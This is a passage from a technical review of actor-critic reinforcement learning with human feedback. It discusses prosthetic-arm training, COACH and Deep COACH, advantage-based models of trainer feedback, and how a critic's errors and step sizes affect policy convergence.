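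This punishment moves the policy in a consistent direction only if it follows some actions more often than others. If the trainer leaves the room, every action gets the same −0.50. Actions above the mean push μ down and actions below it push μ up, so the pushes cancel on average and only noise remains. Suppose instead that the trainer praises half the actions the learner takes in s and ignores the other half. V(s) settles at 0.79, the praised actions get δ = +0.25 and the ignored ones get −0.25. The learner receives the same contrast as if the two keys had been worth +0.25 and −0.25, even though the trainer never presses the negative key.

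A step without human feedback can also act as a reward. With the original values, V(s) = 0.40 and V(s′) = 0.60, such a step gives δ = 0.54 − 0.40 = +0.14, because the learner has moved to a state where the critic predicts more praise. A critic that predicts future feedback can therefore work with fewer key presses than TAMER needs, as long as its predictions are roughly right.

### Training a simulated arm

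Pilarski and colleagues recorded muscle signals from the left arm of one able-bodied subject, with electrodes over the biceps, the triceps and the muscles that bend and extend the wrist. Every ten seconds the subject received a cue to reach, relax or retract the arm. They made two recordings of about five minutes each on different days, one for training and one for testing.

The learner controlled the elbow and wrist of a simulated robot arm by choosing a speed for each joint every 5 milliseconds. Its state consisted of the two joint angles, the difference between the biceps and triceps signals, and the difference between the two wrist signals. Tile coding turned these four numbers into 4,636,426 features, of which 101 were active at any moment. Each joint had its own mean, spread and traces, but both joints shared the critic and its δ.

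Because the joints share δ, the elbow gets credit for what the wrist did, and vice versa. This is probably one reason training in stages helped. The learner first controlled one joint for 100,000 steps while the program moved the other through the desired motion, then the second joint for another 100,000, and finally both together. Pilarski and colleagues report that the stages sped up learning and made the trainer's job easier.

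The trainer watched the simulated arm with a model of the target posture drawn over it. One key gave +0.5, another gave −0.5, and silence counted as 0. Training lasted 300,000 steps and took less than ten minutes of the trainer's time. (At 5 milliseconds a step, 300,000 steps come to 25 minutes of muscle signal, so the trainer either watched a speeded-up arm or was not involved throughout.)

For comparison, a second learner trained for 750,000 steps with a programmed reward of +1 when both joints were within 0.1 radians of their targets and −0.5 otherwise. In evaluation on the training and test recordings, both learners kept the arm on target most of the time. The human-trained arm tended to settle slightly to one side of some targets, which Pilarski and colleagues attributed to the trainer's decisions about what was close enough.

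The result shows that an actor-critic learner can acquire a two-joint movement from key presses alone, but not how well the method would work for an amputee. The muscle signals were recorded from one person with an intact limb, who therefore couldn't adapt to the arm or get frustrated with it. The study also didn't compare the learner with a myopic one, so we can't tell from it how much looking ahead contributed.

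### Late key presses and the reward trace

If the arm moves in real time, a trainer who reacts in half a second presses the key 100 steps after the action. By then, the eligibility traces have decayed too far to credit that action. With λ = 0.3, less than 3 percent of an action's credit remains after three steps, or 15 milliseconds.

Keeping the target posture the same for ten seconds at a time, or 2,000 steps, probably made up for much of the delay. When a press came half a second late, the arm was usually still in the posture the trainer was judging. The critic could then learn to assign a high value to this posture when the muscles gave the matching signal. Movements toward the posture would raise V and produce a positive δ on their own. A task with constantly changing targets would not compensate for the delay in this way.

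A sparse signal causes another difficulty at this speed. Suppose the arm holds the right posture and the trainer gives +0.5 every two seconds, or once every 400 steps. The average signal is 0.00125 per step, and with this study's discount factor, γ = 0.99, V settles at about 0.125. When the trainer presses the key, δ = 0.5 + 0.124 − 0.125, or about 0.499. At every other step it is −0.00125. The critic has learned how much praise the posture earns but can't predict the exact step of a key press, so nearly every press produces an error almost as large as the reward itself. Praise stops changing the policy only when the critic can predict its timing as well as its amount.

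Pilarski and colleagues saw something like this. To deal with it, they gave the reward a trace of its own:

r ← 0.01r + h

The reward on each step is the value of any new key press plus a trace of the previous step's reward. Without this trace, δ reportedly stayed high, and μ and σ did not settle on an accurate policy.

The remark makes sense, but the formula doesn't fit it well. A factor of 0.01 keeps only 1 percent of the reward at each step, so a press of 0.5 becomes 0.005 on the next step and 0.00005 on the one after. That adds about 1 percent to the total and lasts hardly any longer than the press. A factor of 0.99 would halve the reward about every 69 steps, or a third of a second, which matches the stated aim of bridging the gap between human and machine speeds. The 0.01 may be a misprint, though later studies from the same laboratory give the same value. The trace also runs forward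 in time, so it credits actions after the key press, whereas TAMER's delay distribution credits earlier actions, the only ones the trainer can have seen.

### Does inconsistent feedback widen the search?

In the arm study, the spread σ started at 1,023, equal to the fastest command the motors would accept, so at first the arm moved almost at random. In the run that Pilarski and colleagues plot, σ had fallen by the end to about 1 in the relaxed posture, under 200 while reaching and under 400 while retracting. They attribute this to δ, which shrank as the critic's predictions improved. They expect δ to rise if the trainer's wishes change, and σ to rise with it, so that the learner explores again. They also warn that a trainer who is inconsistent for a long time could raise σ in the same way and spoil a good policy.

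The update rule supports only part of this. Write z for the distance of the action from the mean in standard deviations, z = (a − μ)/σ. Leaving the trace aside, one step changes log σ by

α δ (z² − 1)

The average of z² is exactly 1, so the average of the factor in brackets is zero. If δ doesn't depend on which action the learner drew, the average change is

α × E[δ] × E[z² − 1] = 0

This holds whether δ is large or small, positive or negative. A large error does not widen the search by being large.

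Inconsistent feedback does add noise. The factor z² − 1 has a variance of 2, so if δ switches randomly between +0.5 and −0.5 and α = 0.01, log σ moves up or down by about 0.007 per step. After 10,000 such steps, σ will typically have grown or shrunk by a factor of about two, and the mean will have drifted by around half a standard deviation. The warning that inconsistent feedback can spoil a good policy is therefore right, but σ is as likely to become too small as too large. The exception is a policy whose σ has already fallen to the lower limit, which was 1 in the arm study, because σ can then only increase.

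The policy widens systematically only if δ is higher for actions far from the mean than for actions near it. This can happen when the trainer changes the target behaviour. If the new target is two standard deviations from the mean, a sampled action that hits it and earns praise gives z² − 1 = 3, so σ grows. If the target is only half a standard deviation away, z² − 1 = −0.75, so σ shrinks while the mean moves toward the target. σ also grows if the trainer punishes the old behaviour and ignores everything else, but not if the trainer stops giving feedback altogether, because the missing praise lowers δ equally for all actions.

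The same reasoning may also explain why σ fell during training. Once the mean is about right, actions near it are rewarded more than actions far from it, which narrows the policy. The critic's predictions improve over the same period, so δ and σ shrink together without one causing the other.

Pilarski and colleagues didn't test an inconsistent trainer. The nearest evidence comes from the 2012 study by Degris and colleagues, in which a wheeled robot received a programmed reward for reaching a target speed quickly without drawing much current. They held the robot off the ground for 200 episodes, then set it down, so that its weight and wheel friction affected its motion. The policy's spread, σ, rose sharply after the change, and the robot gradually learned a new policy. There were only two runs, and in one of them σ rose again around episode 600, when the learner found a better way to accelerate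 although its surroundings hadn't changed. The update rule explains this second rise, since it increases σ when an action far from the mean turns out to be good. Neither rise is much evidence of how the policy would respond to a trainer whose feedback is merely erratic.

The trainer can switch learning off once the arm works well, to protect the policy from erratic feedback. Pilarski and colleagues mention this option but would prefer a method that keeps the reward signal consistent when the trainer is less active, because a frozen policy can't adapt to changes in the wearer or the limb.

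### Controlling and rating a robot at once

In daily use, the wearer of a prosthesis would have to control the limb with muscle signals and judge its movements at the same time. In their 2016 study of the Nao robot, Mathewson and Pilarski had one man do both. The robot's right arm bent and straightened in a fixed rhythm, and the learner had to make the left elbow copy it. The man tensed and relaxed his forearm in time with the movement to signal its phase to the learner, and he pressed the reward keys with his other hand.

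The study compared four sources of reward over 40,000 steps, about 20 minutes. The fixed reward was +1 when the elbow was within 0.1 radians of its target and −0.5 otherwise. The relative reward replaced the −0.5 with a penalty that grew with the error. The other two were the man's key presses alone, and the fixed reward plus his key presses.

Key presses alone led to the largest errors. Mathewson and Pilarski suspect that noise in the feedback and errors in the reward trace were the cause, and they add that doing two things at once was tiring. In simulation, the relative reward and the fixed reward with key presses added both gave smaller errors than the fixed reward alone. A person's judgement may help most when the programmed reward is crude, because a reward that already measures the size of the error leaves the person little to add. There was only one subject, so this is only a suggestion.

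Adding key presses to a programmed reward is a form of the reward shaping that did badly in Mountain Car once the trainers stopped. Mathewson and Pilarski also warn that adding the two signals can change the task, and that inconsistent feedback keeps changing it.

In *Reinforcement Learning based Embodied Agents Modelling Human Users*, Mathewson and Pilarski (2017) replaced the person with a simulated trainer so they could vary how often it gave feedback, how often the feedback was correct, and how much of each reward carried over to the next step. Without any feedback, the average error was 0.22 radians. The best combination of settings lowered it to 0.12, and the worst raised it to 0.38.

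The feedback in the best combination was correct only 60 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent in the worst. The difference in carry-over may explain this surprising result. The best combination kept half of each reward at every step, so a key press counted for twice its face value in total. The worst kept 90 percent, so each press counted for ten times its face value and outweighed the programmed reward. It also gave feedback more often. The result could also be due to chance, because the best figure comes from seven runs and the worst from four, and both were picked from a large grid of combinations.

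A larger study with real people followed in *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback* (2017). Mathewson and Pilarski had 13 participants work with a simulated Nao under three conditions, in random order: giving only muscle signals, only feedback (with simulated muscle signals), or both. Each run lasted 10,400 steps, a little over five minutes, and the learner always received a programmed reward too. Mathewson and Pilarski measured the elbow's error over the last 5,000 steps, how far the muscle signal was from the ideal one, and the number and timing of key presses.

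None of the three conditions differed significantly in elbow error or in the quality of the muscle signal. According to the abstract, people seem to give less feedback when they also have to control the robot, but the difference in the number of key presses was not significant either. Some participants did worse when they had both jobs, and several said it was hard to concentrate on both. With 13 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The task was also easy, because the programmed reward measured the size of the error, and every run converged, even without human feedback. Having both jobs might lead to clearly worse results on a harder task.

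Some participants pressed the keys more than 400 times in a run, and others far less. Those who gave the most feedback tended to have more accurate robots, but it isn't clear which caused which, since people may praise a robot more when it is doing well.

The timing of the feedback matters more for the critic. People pressed the keys mostly while the arm was holding still, and much less while it was moving between positions. Some said they trained for stability first and worked on the transitions later. A critic trained on such feedback learns to predict praise for holding still. When the arm has to move, the praise stops and δ turns negative, just when the learner most needs feedback on which movements are good. The critic can learn to predict less praise during transitions, but only if the state distinguishes them from the pauses. In this study, the state consisted of the elbow angle and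 the muscle signal, which lagged about two-thirds of a second behind the movement.

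## When feedback follows the learner's progress

Trainers may change their judgement of an action as the learner gets better. Parents applaud when their child first cycles ten wobbly metres, but the same ride a year later would worry them. Feedback that varies in this way with how the learner has been behaving is called policy-dependent. TAMER instead assumes that a given action in a given state always deserves about the same signal.

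### The virtual dog

Trainers often give less feedback as training goes on, which makes sense if people mainly reward improvement. Tired trainers would also give less feedback, so MacGlashan and colleagues designed an experiment in which fatigue could not explain the result.

People recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, trained a virtual dog to cross a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green squares. They were told that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and they saw examples of each. Bad dogs walked straight through the green squares, alright dogs avoided them but took a detour, and good dogs took the shortest route around them. After every step, the participant set a slider between −50 and 50. Its labels ranged from a mild electric shock and scolding to praise and treats, and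 0 meant "do nothing".

Training lasted three episodes, and the dog followed a script whatever the participant did. In the first two episodes, its behavior was bad, alright or good, depending on the participant's group. In the third, it took the alright route for every group. MacGlashan and colleagues compared the feedback on the first step of the third episode, when all three groups were judging the same action in the same place.

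| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

Feedback in each group differed significantly from zero, although the result for the bad group (Z = 1.71) is significant only in a one-sided test. There is stronger evidence that feedback in the bad group differed from feedback in each of the other two groups (p < 0.01 for both comparisons, after correction for multiple tests). The alright and good groups did not differ from each other.

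People's feedback on the same action can change from punishment to praise depending on what the learner did before. Fatigue can't explain this, because all the participants were in their third episode. The cause is less clear. Participants had both seen the dog's earlier behaviour and heard it called bad, alright or good, so the label may have contributed. The dog also ignored two episodes of feedback, which a real learner would not do. The study tested only a single step on a single grid, so it can't show whether people keep adjusting their standards over a long training session, or whether the size of their feedback matches the size of the improvement.

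### Feedback as an advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues propose the advantage as a model of such feedback. Suppose three actions lead to returns of 2, 5 and 10. If the learner nearly always picks the worst action, V is about 2 and the middle action has an advantage of about +3. Once the learner nearly always picks the best action, V is about 10 and the middle action's advantage is about −5. The best action's advantage shrinks from about +8 to about 0.

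A trainer who gives feedback this way rewards a half-right action while it is an improvement and punishes it once it no longer is, gives more feedback for bigger changes, and gradually stops praising what the learner has mastered. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that these are established techniques in behaviour analysis, the psychology of training by reward and punishment.

The dog data only partly fit this model. The model correctly predicts praise after bad behaviour and punishment after good behaviour. But for a dog that always takes the alright route, taking it again has an advantage of zero, and participants gave it −18.3 on average. They may have judged the dog against the task they had been set, or become annoyed that it hadn't learned. The experiment is therefore good evidence that feedback depends on the policy, but weaker evidence that feedback equals the advantage.

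### COACH

If a person's signal is roughly an advantage, it can go straight into the policy gradient. An actor-critic method uses δ there only because δ is an estimate of the advantage. MacGlashan and colleagues replace δ with h and remove the learned critic altogether:

θ ← θ + α h ∇log π(a|s)

In the COACH algorithm (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), a person does the critic's job. An unrelated algorithm, Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans, has the same acronym.

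The signal h can differ from the exact advantage and still move the policy the right way on average. Let Q(s,a) be the action value for the task the trainer has in mind, and suppose that h is on average Q(s,a) − v(s), where v(s) is any standard that doesn't depend on the action. The standard then acts as a baseline, and subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged. If v = V, the signal is the advantage. If v is higher, the trainer is harder to please, as the people with alright dogs seem to have been. The updates are then noisier, as with any poor baseline.

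In COACH, silence (h = 0) leaves the policy unchanged, whereas in the prosthetic-arm algorithm, a critic that had learned to predict praise turned a missing key press into an error of −0.50. A press of +0.5 also has the same multiplier the hundredth time as the first, because COACH subtracts no prediction from it. The trainer therefore has to give less praise if it is to fade as the learner improves.

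### Real-time COACH

A robot that acts every 33 milliseconds needs a way to match late key presses to earlier actions. Real-time COACH does the following at each time step t.

1. It draws an action from the policy and carries it out.
2. It adds up any feedback that has just arrived, so several quick presses make one large h.
3. It goes back d steps and updates several eligibility traces, each with its own λ: e_λ ← λe_λ + ∇log π(a_{t−d}|s_{t−d}).
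4. It updates the policy with the trace the trainer has selected: θ ← θ + α h e_λ.

The trainer can select a trace explicitly or through the choice of key. MacGlashan and colleagues trained a TurtleBot with d set to 6 steps, or 0.198 seconds, and three feedback values. Presses of +1 and −1 used a trace with λ = 0.95, which halves about every 0.45 seconds. With this trace, an action taken 0.8 seconds before the press, at the slow end of human reaction times, gets about 40 percent of the credit given to one taken 0.2 seconds before the press.

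A press of +4 used λ = 0.9999. At this robot's speed, the eligibility trace then takes nearly four minutes to halve, so an action from two minutes earlier keeps about 70 percent of its credit. Pressing the key therefore rewards more or less everything the robot has done in the session, which is useful after a long sequence that went well but also strengthens any mistakes along the way.

### Simulated trainers

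Before using the robot, MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with Q-learning, a standard method for learning action values, and with a simplified TAMER. The learner had to cross an 8-by-5 grid to a goal worth +5 without entering a row of squares worth −1 each. A program supplied one of three kinds of feedback, and they ran each combination of algorithm and feedback 99 times.

- With the task's own rewards as feedback, Q-learning did best. TAMER could fail to learn, and COACH did poorly with λ = 0 because the reward at the goal couldn't reach earlier actions. With λ = 0.9, COACH learned reasonable behaviour, though more slowly than Q-learning.
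- With +1 for every correct action, Q-learning fell into loops that avoided the goal. TAMER did slightly better than COACH, and both did well.
- With the exact advantage of the current policy, COACH did best. Q-learning still failed in 14 percent of runs after 100 episodes, and 29 percent of TAMER runs never improved at all.

Each method did best with the feedback it was designed for, so it is worth finding out what kind people give. The comparison doesn't show that people give advantages. The TAMER result also needs some caution, because the published update for this comparison adds αh to the old prediction without first subtracting that prediction from h. A program using this formula would accumulate feedback, whereas the original TAMER fits its predictions to the feedback.

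### When the critic becomes redundant

One might still want a learned critic alongside the person, for example to fill in when feedback is sparse. If the person's signal is exactly the advantage of the current policy, however, the critic has nothing to learn. Write V_h(s) for its prediction of the discounted sum of human signals, to distinguish it from V, the value of the task itself. Advantages average to zero under the policy in every state, so the expected signal is zero now and at every later step:

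V_h(s) = E[h₀ + γh₁ + γ²h₂ + …] = 0

Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, use the same fact about later advantages in their analysis of COACH. With V_h = 0 everywhere, the temporal-difference error is

δ = h + γ × 0 − 0 = h

and the actor's update is the same with or without the critic. It also means that a learner can't collect praise on average by carrying on as it is, so a habitual loop has no positive value.

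Real trainers probably need time to notice that a learner has changed. Suppose the trainer still compares each action with an old policy while the learner follows a better one. In terms of the task's rewards r, the signal is then on average

h = r + γV_old(s′) − V_old(s)

When the critic sums these signals along the learner's path, the γV_old(s′) from one step cancels the −V_old from the next. What is left is the sum of the rewards minus the first V_old, so

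V_h(s) = V_new(s) − V_old(s)

The critic learns how much the learner has improved since the trainer last updated their standard. In the two-button example, where left returned 10 and right returned 4, V was 7 when the robot chose at random and 9.4 once it pressed left nine times in ten. A trainer still using 7 as the standard gives +3 for left and −3 for right. If each press ends the episode, the critic learns to predict the average feedback, 9.4 − 7 = 2.4. The error δ is then 3 − 2.4 = 0.6 for left and −3 − 2.4 = −5.4 for right. These are exactly the advantages under the current policy, so an accurate critic can correct for a trainer whose standard is out of date.

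The reverse happens when the trainer catches up and the critic lags. The trainer now gives +0.6 for left, but the critic still predicts 2.4, so δ = −1.8 and a correct press counts as a mistake. The harm is limited because the same 2.4 is subtracted for both buttons, so it acts as a baseline and only adds noise.

Out-of-date predictions do more damage in a task with several steps, because the next state depends on the action. If one action leads to a state where the critic still predicts 2.4 and another to a state where it correctly predicts 0, the first gets an undeserved bonus of 2.16 at γ = 0.9. The actor therefore learns to favor states where the trainer used to give praise. With a step size of 0.1, a table entry of 2.4 takes about seven visits to halve if later signals average zero. COACH avoids this problem by making no predictions, but for the same reason it can't correct for a trainer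 whose standard is out of date.

### Training the TurtleBot

MacGlashan and colleagues then taught a TurtleBot five behaviours involving a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top. The robot could drive forward or backward, turn either way or do nothing, and it saw the objects through a camera. Its policy used colour features that the researchers designed by hand.

Three of the behaviours were simple reactions: following the ball, approaching it from a distance but backing away when close, and backing away when close but turning away when far. The trainer had to build up the other two in stages. To make the robot alternate between the ball and the cylinder, the trainer taught it to approach and then turn away from each one separately, then put both in view. To teach it to drive to the cylinder, the trainer used what animal trainers call lure training. The trainer first taught it to follow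 the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and pressed +4.

COACH learned each behaviour in less than two minutes, including the time spent checking that it worked. TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but neither of the staged ones. TAMER tended to forget old behaviour while learning something new, and it had no way to reward a long sequence of actions at once.

A separate test showed how a reward could make TAMER unlearn a behaviour. The trainer used many rapid presses to teach the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded this with a single press, and the robot drove forward.

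TAMER predicts the size of the signal, so praise that is smaller than predicted lowers its estimate, Ĥ. Suppose Ĥ is 5 for staying and 3 for driving forward. A press of +1 for staying gives an error of −4, and if the correction lowers Ĥ for staying below 3, driving forward becomes the preferred action. A temporal-difference critic can have a similar problem, since praise that falls short of its prediction makes δ negative. In COACH, any positive signal makes the action more probable.

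The only trainer was one of the authors, who deliberately rewarded improvement and reduced the praise as the robot learned. The study therefore shows how fast COACH can learn from a trainer who uses it as intended, but not what a newcomer would achieve. TAMER may also have suffered from being trained with techniques it wasn't designed for. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, add that it is unclear how COACH compares with other versions of TAMER, such as the one with an actor or those that also use an environment reward.

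### Deep COACH

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) adapted COACH to learn from raw images in the video game Minecraft. It used the same kind of pretrained autoencoder as Deep TAMER, here trained on 10,000 images collected by a random policy. The human feedback only had to train two small layers on top, with no more than 30 hidden units.

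Deep COACH also reuses old feedback. It stores each +1 or −1 signal with a window of up to ten steps that led to it, and keeps training on random samples of these windows. Because the policy has since changed, it multiplies each step's gradient by the action's current probability divided by its probability when the learner took it. This ratio accounts for the change in the policy, but not for any change in the trainer's standards. A clumsy move that earned +1 early in training is still stored with that +1, even if the trainer would now punish it.

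Another addition, entropy regularisation, pushes the action probabilities closer to equal. Arumugam and colleagues had noticed that the original COACH could become "locked" into repeating one action, and no amount of feedback would change it. The policy gradient helps explain why, because it shrinks as an action becomes more likely. In the two-button example, ∇log π for the left button is 1 minus its probability, so it falls from 0.5 when both buttons are equally likely to 0.001 when the robot presses left 99.9 percent of the time. A punishment then has only 1/500 of its original effect. Keeping the probabilities close together lets a few signals change which action is most likely.

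Arumugam and colleagues tested the method on two tasks in a 10-by-10 room, with two of them acting as trainers and the game slowed to a fifth of its normal speed. In one task, the learner had to find a gold block in the middle of the room, and in the other it had to keep walking clockwise around the edge. They ran five trials of the first task and three of the second. Deep COACH learned each behaviour in 10 to 15 minutes, from fewer than 100 feedback signals.

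Deep COACH and Deep TAMER both learned to reach the block consistently within a few episodes, while the original COACH, which used a linear policy on the same image features, sometimes failed to reach it at all. On the second task, Deep COACH walked a regular circuit of the room, while Deep TAMER also went around it but kept stopping. Late in training, Deep COACH sometimes cut across the middle after updates from its stored feedback. It usually recovered after a few more updates, but in some trials Deep TAMER never recovered from its lapses. Removing the feedback model therefore did not eliminate forgetting, but it may have made forgetting easier to reverse.

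On the gold-block task, most of the feedback was negative and came early, and on both tasks the trainers gave less feedback as the learner improved. The advantage model predicts this pattern, but these trainers knew the algorithm and had written the paper about it, so the study is better evidence about the method than about how people naturally give feedback. Deep TAMER's trainers also gave less feedback over time.

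### Do people really give advantages?

If the advantage model is taken literally, a trainer's feedback should average zero under the learner's current policy. Yet nearly all the TAMER trainers that Knox and Stone reviewed gave more praise than punishment. Trainers who judge an improving learner against its earlier policy would give some extra praise, because their average feedback would reflect the improvement. But this can't easily explain why many trainers give mostly praise even at the start, when the learner has hardly improved.

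*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) provides more recent evidence that standards shift. Ji and Chen analysed ratings from 50 people who watched learners play three simple video games and scored them continuously between −1 and 1. They suspected that people reward exploration early on and later expect the learner to pursue the goal. They used a neural network to group similar stretches of play and plotted them, coloured by rating. Similar play often received very different ratings, though the pattern was less clear in Bowling than in the two games that required more exploration.

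Shifting standards would produce such plots, but so would careless or random ratings. Telling these explanations apart would require showing that ratings of the same behaviour fall as the learner improves. Testing the advantage model would also require checking whether they fall in proportion to the rise in V.

People can also give feedback on how far the learner has progressed through a task, rather than on its latest action. *How Much Progress Did I Make?* (2024) had online participants watch robot demonstrations and either score them from 0 to 100 or say how much progress the robot had made. The study used two groups of 20 people for short tasks and two groups of 18 for a longer one, and found that the progress ratings contained information that the scores did not. Progress is closer to the value of a state than to the advantage of an action. If a trainer's signal means progress, using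 it directly in place of δ would reward whatever the learner does near the end of the task. The change in progress from one step to the next would be a better substitute.

Shah and colleagues also consider trainers who give the immediate reward for each step, and trainers who mark each action as right (1) or wrong (0) according to a policy they have in mind. Citing earlier behavioural research, the researchers note that people don't typically give immediate rewards. Right-or-wrong feedback doesn't change with the learner's progress, so it is the kind TAMER is designed for, but it can also work in COACH.

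Trainers also differ in when they give no feedback. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes work by Loftin and colleagues, who found that some trainers reward correct actions and ignore mistakes, some mainly punish mistakes, and others give hardly any feedback. A trainer's experience with pets can affect which style they use.

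In one-step COACH, rewarding only correct actions (+1 or 0) produces the same policy update on average as punishing only mistakes (0 or −1), because the two signals differ by 1 for every action and a constant difference cancels out of the policy gradient. This requires the learner to try different actions, however. Deep COACH always takes the most probable action so that trainers can see clearly what it has learned. If that action is wrong, a trainer who only rewards correct actions gives no new feedback, while one who punishes mistakes can get the learner to try another action.

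Instructions to trainers can also change what their silence means. In a study by Cederborg and colleagues that Zhang and colleagues also describe, the experimenters told trainers that the learner would treat silence as positive or as negative. The learner had to interpret silence accordingly to perform well. COACH's rule that silence means no change is therefore partly a convention, and it works best if the trainer knows about it.

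## When the critic stays stable and accurate

A learned critic always makes some errors, and how much harm they do depends on where they occur.

### How a critic's errors reach the policy

Suppose the critic's estimate for each state is the true value plus an error e(s), which is positive where the critic is too optimistic. (This e is unrelated to the trace.) Putting the estimates into the TD error and averaging over everything that can follow action a gives

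E[δ | s, a] = A(s,a) + γE[e(s′) | s, a] − e(s)

The last term is the same for every action in s, so it acts as a baseline and does not affect the average update. The middle term can differ between actions because they lead to different states. When it does, it biases the policy.

Take two equally likely actions with advantages of 0.2 and −0.2, and let γ = 0.9. The critic is right everywhere except in the state that follows the worse action, which it overvalues by 0.5. The average δ is still 0.2 for the better action, but for the worse one it is

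−0.2 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.25

The actor now favours the worse action. With a single parameter θ, as in the two-button example, the average update should be +0.1 but is −0.0125. If the critic overvalued both next states by 0.5, the averages would be 0.65 and 0.25, and the gap between the actions would still be the correct 0.4. A critic can therefore be far too optimistic overall without misleading the actor, while a smaller error in the value of just one state, about 0.44 here, is enough to reverse the actor's preference.

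In *Natural actor–critic algorithms*, Bhatnagar, Sutton and colleagues (2009) derive the resulting bias for a learner that maximises its average reward per step. They compare the critic's prediction for each state with what it would predict for that state after looking one step ahead. Once a linear critic has settled, the differences average to zero over the states the policy visits. The gradient can still be biased, because changing the policy changes how often the learner visits each state. It follows from their equations that the bias pushes the policy toward states where the critic's prediction is higher than its one-step lookahead.

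Whether the mistake lasts depends on how the critic stores its values. If the overvalued state has its own table entry and the predictions after it are correct, two visits with a step size of 0.1 reduce the error from 0.5 to 0.405, and the better action ranks higher again. If the state shares its features with others, there may be no weights that give the correct value for all of them, in which case more data won't help.

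### What longer traces cost

A longer trace reduces the actor's dependence on the critic's next prediction. With the fading sum of TD errors that Schulman and colleagues use, the average estimate for an action becomes

A(s,a) − e(s) + γ(1−λ) E[ e(s₁) + γλ e(s₂) + (γλ)² e(s₃) + … ]

where s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the states that follow. At λ = 1 the factor (1−λ) removes every later error, and only the harmless e(s) remains.

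A higher λ increases the variance of the advantage estimate. If each step's TD error has the same variance and the errors are uncorrelated, as they are with an exact critic, the estimate's variance in a long episode is about 1/(1 − (γλ)²) times that of a single TD error. The figures for the example above, with γ = 0.9, are as follows.

| λ | Bias for the worse action | Its average estimate | Variance compared with one step |
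|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.025 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.045 | −0.155 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.2 | 5.3 |

Even λ = 0.5 puts the actions back in the right order while adding little variance. The added variance rises steeply with the discount factor, and at γ = 0.99 and λ = 1 the total is about 50 times the variance of one step. When a person supplies the signal, all their mistakes and changes of mind over the period the trace covers contribute to this variance.

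### A critic that learns faster than the actor

So far we have assumed that the critic's target is fixed, but V is the value function of the current policy, so it changes as the actor learns. If the correct value of a state rises by 0.01 per visit and the critic closes a tenth of the gap each time (a step size of 0.1), its estimate ends up about 0.1 behind. A step size of 0.5 would reduce the lag to 0.02 but make the estimate noisier. If individual signals have a standard deviation of 0.5, the estimate's standard deviation is about 0.11 at the smaller step size and 0.29 at the larger one.

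The other way to reduce the lag is to slow the actor down. Konda and Tsitsiklis, in *On Actor-Critic Algorithms*, turned this into a convergence proof for linear critics. Both step sizes shrink over time, slowly enough that each still adds up to infinity but fast enough that their squares have a finite sum. The actor's step size must also shrink faster, so that its ratio to the critic's goes to zero. For example, the step sizes at step k could be

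α_w = 1/k^0.6 and α_θ = 1/k^0.9

After a million steps, the actor's step size is about 1.6 percent of the critic's. The critic therefore learns as if the policy were almost fixed, and the actor updates as if the critic had finished learning.

Under these conditions and several others, Konda and Tsitsiklis prove that the policy gradient comes arbitrarily close to zero again and again if the critic uses full traces (λ = 1). With shorter traces, the gradient's size repeatedly falls below any chosen threshold, provided that λ is close enough to 1. When the gradient is zero, no small change to θ would improve the policy to first order, but the policy may still be a poor one.

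The most demanding of the other conditions is that the learner keeps exploring. Every policy the actor might adopt must give every action some probability, and these policies must share a lower limit on how readily the learner returns to a reference state. The critic must also learn from actions that the current policy chose. Konda and Tsitsiklis shrink the actor's step further when the critic's weights are large, so that a badly wrong critic can't move the policy far in the wrong direction in one update.

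The prosthetic-arm algorithm resembles the setup in this theorem because its critic's step size was ten times its actor's. However, the theorem doesn't cover it, because neither step size shrank and λ was only 0.3.

### Compatible features

Konda and Tsitsiklis also show that the critic does not need to learn all of Q. The policy gradient is the average of Q(s,a) ∇log π(a|s), so any part of Q that is uncorrelated with every component of ∇log π does not affect the gradient. A linear critic can omit that part as long as its features include the components of ∇log π. Researchers call such features compatible with the actor.

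The two-button example needs only one weight, w. When both buttons are equally likely, ∇log π is +0.5 for left and −0.5 for right, and the returns are 10 and 4. The critic predicts w × 0.5 for left and w × (−0.5) for right. The squared error is smallest at w = 6, which gives predictions of +3 and −3. Both are 7 below the returns, but they are exactly the advantages. The average update is 0.5 × 3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−3) × (−0.5) = 1.5, the same as with the true returns.

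These features change whenever the policy does, so the critic has to estimate changing values from changing features. Most proofs avoid this by keeping the features fixed. In *Non-Asymptotic Analysis for Single-Loop (Natural) Actor-Critic with Compatible Function Approximation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out that fixed features leave an error that remains however long training lasts. They prove that compatible features remove this error while keeping the best known rate for how much data training needs. Large neural critics can also reduce the error, but Wang and colleagues note that the convergence proofs for these critics require strict conditions that are hard to verify.

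Compatible features are a remedy for critics that estimate Q or the advantage, but the arm's critic estimated V and passed δ to the actor. Bhatnagar and colleagues were the first to prove convergence for this arrangement, in which the actor's own update bootstraps too. They showed that the policy ends up close to a local maximum of the average reward if the bias from the critic's features is small enough. They assume bounded rewards, keep θ within fixed limits and again let the critic learn faster than the actor. (The published step-size formula has the actor and critic reversed, but the text makes the intended order clear.) They leave open how good the final policy is.

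### Single-timescale methods and finite-time bounds

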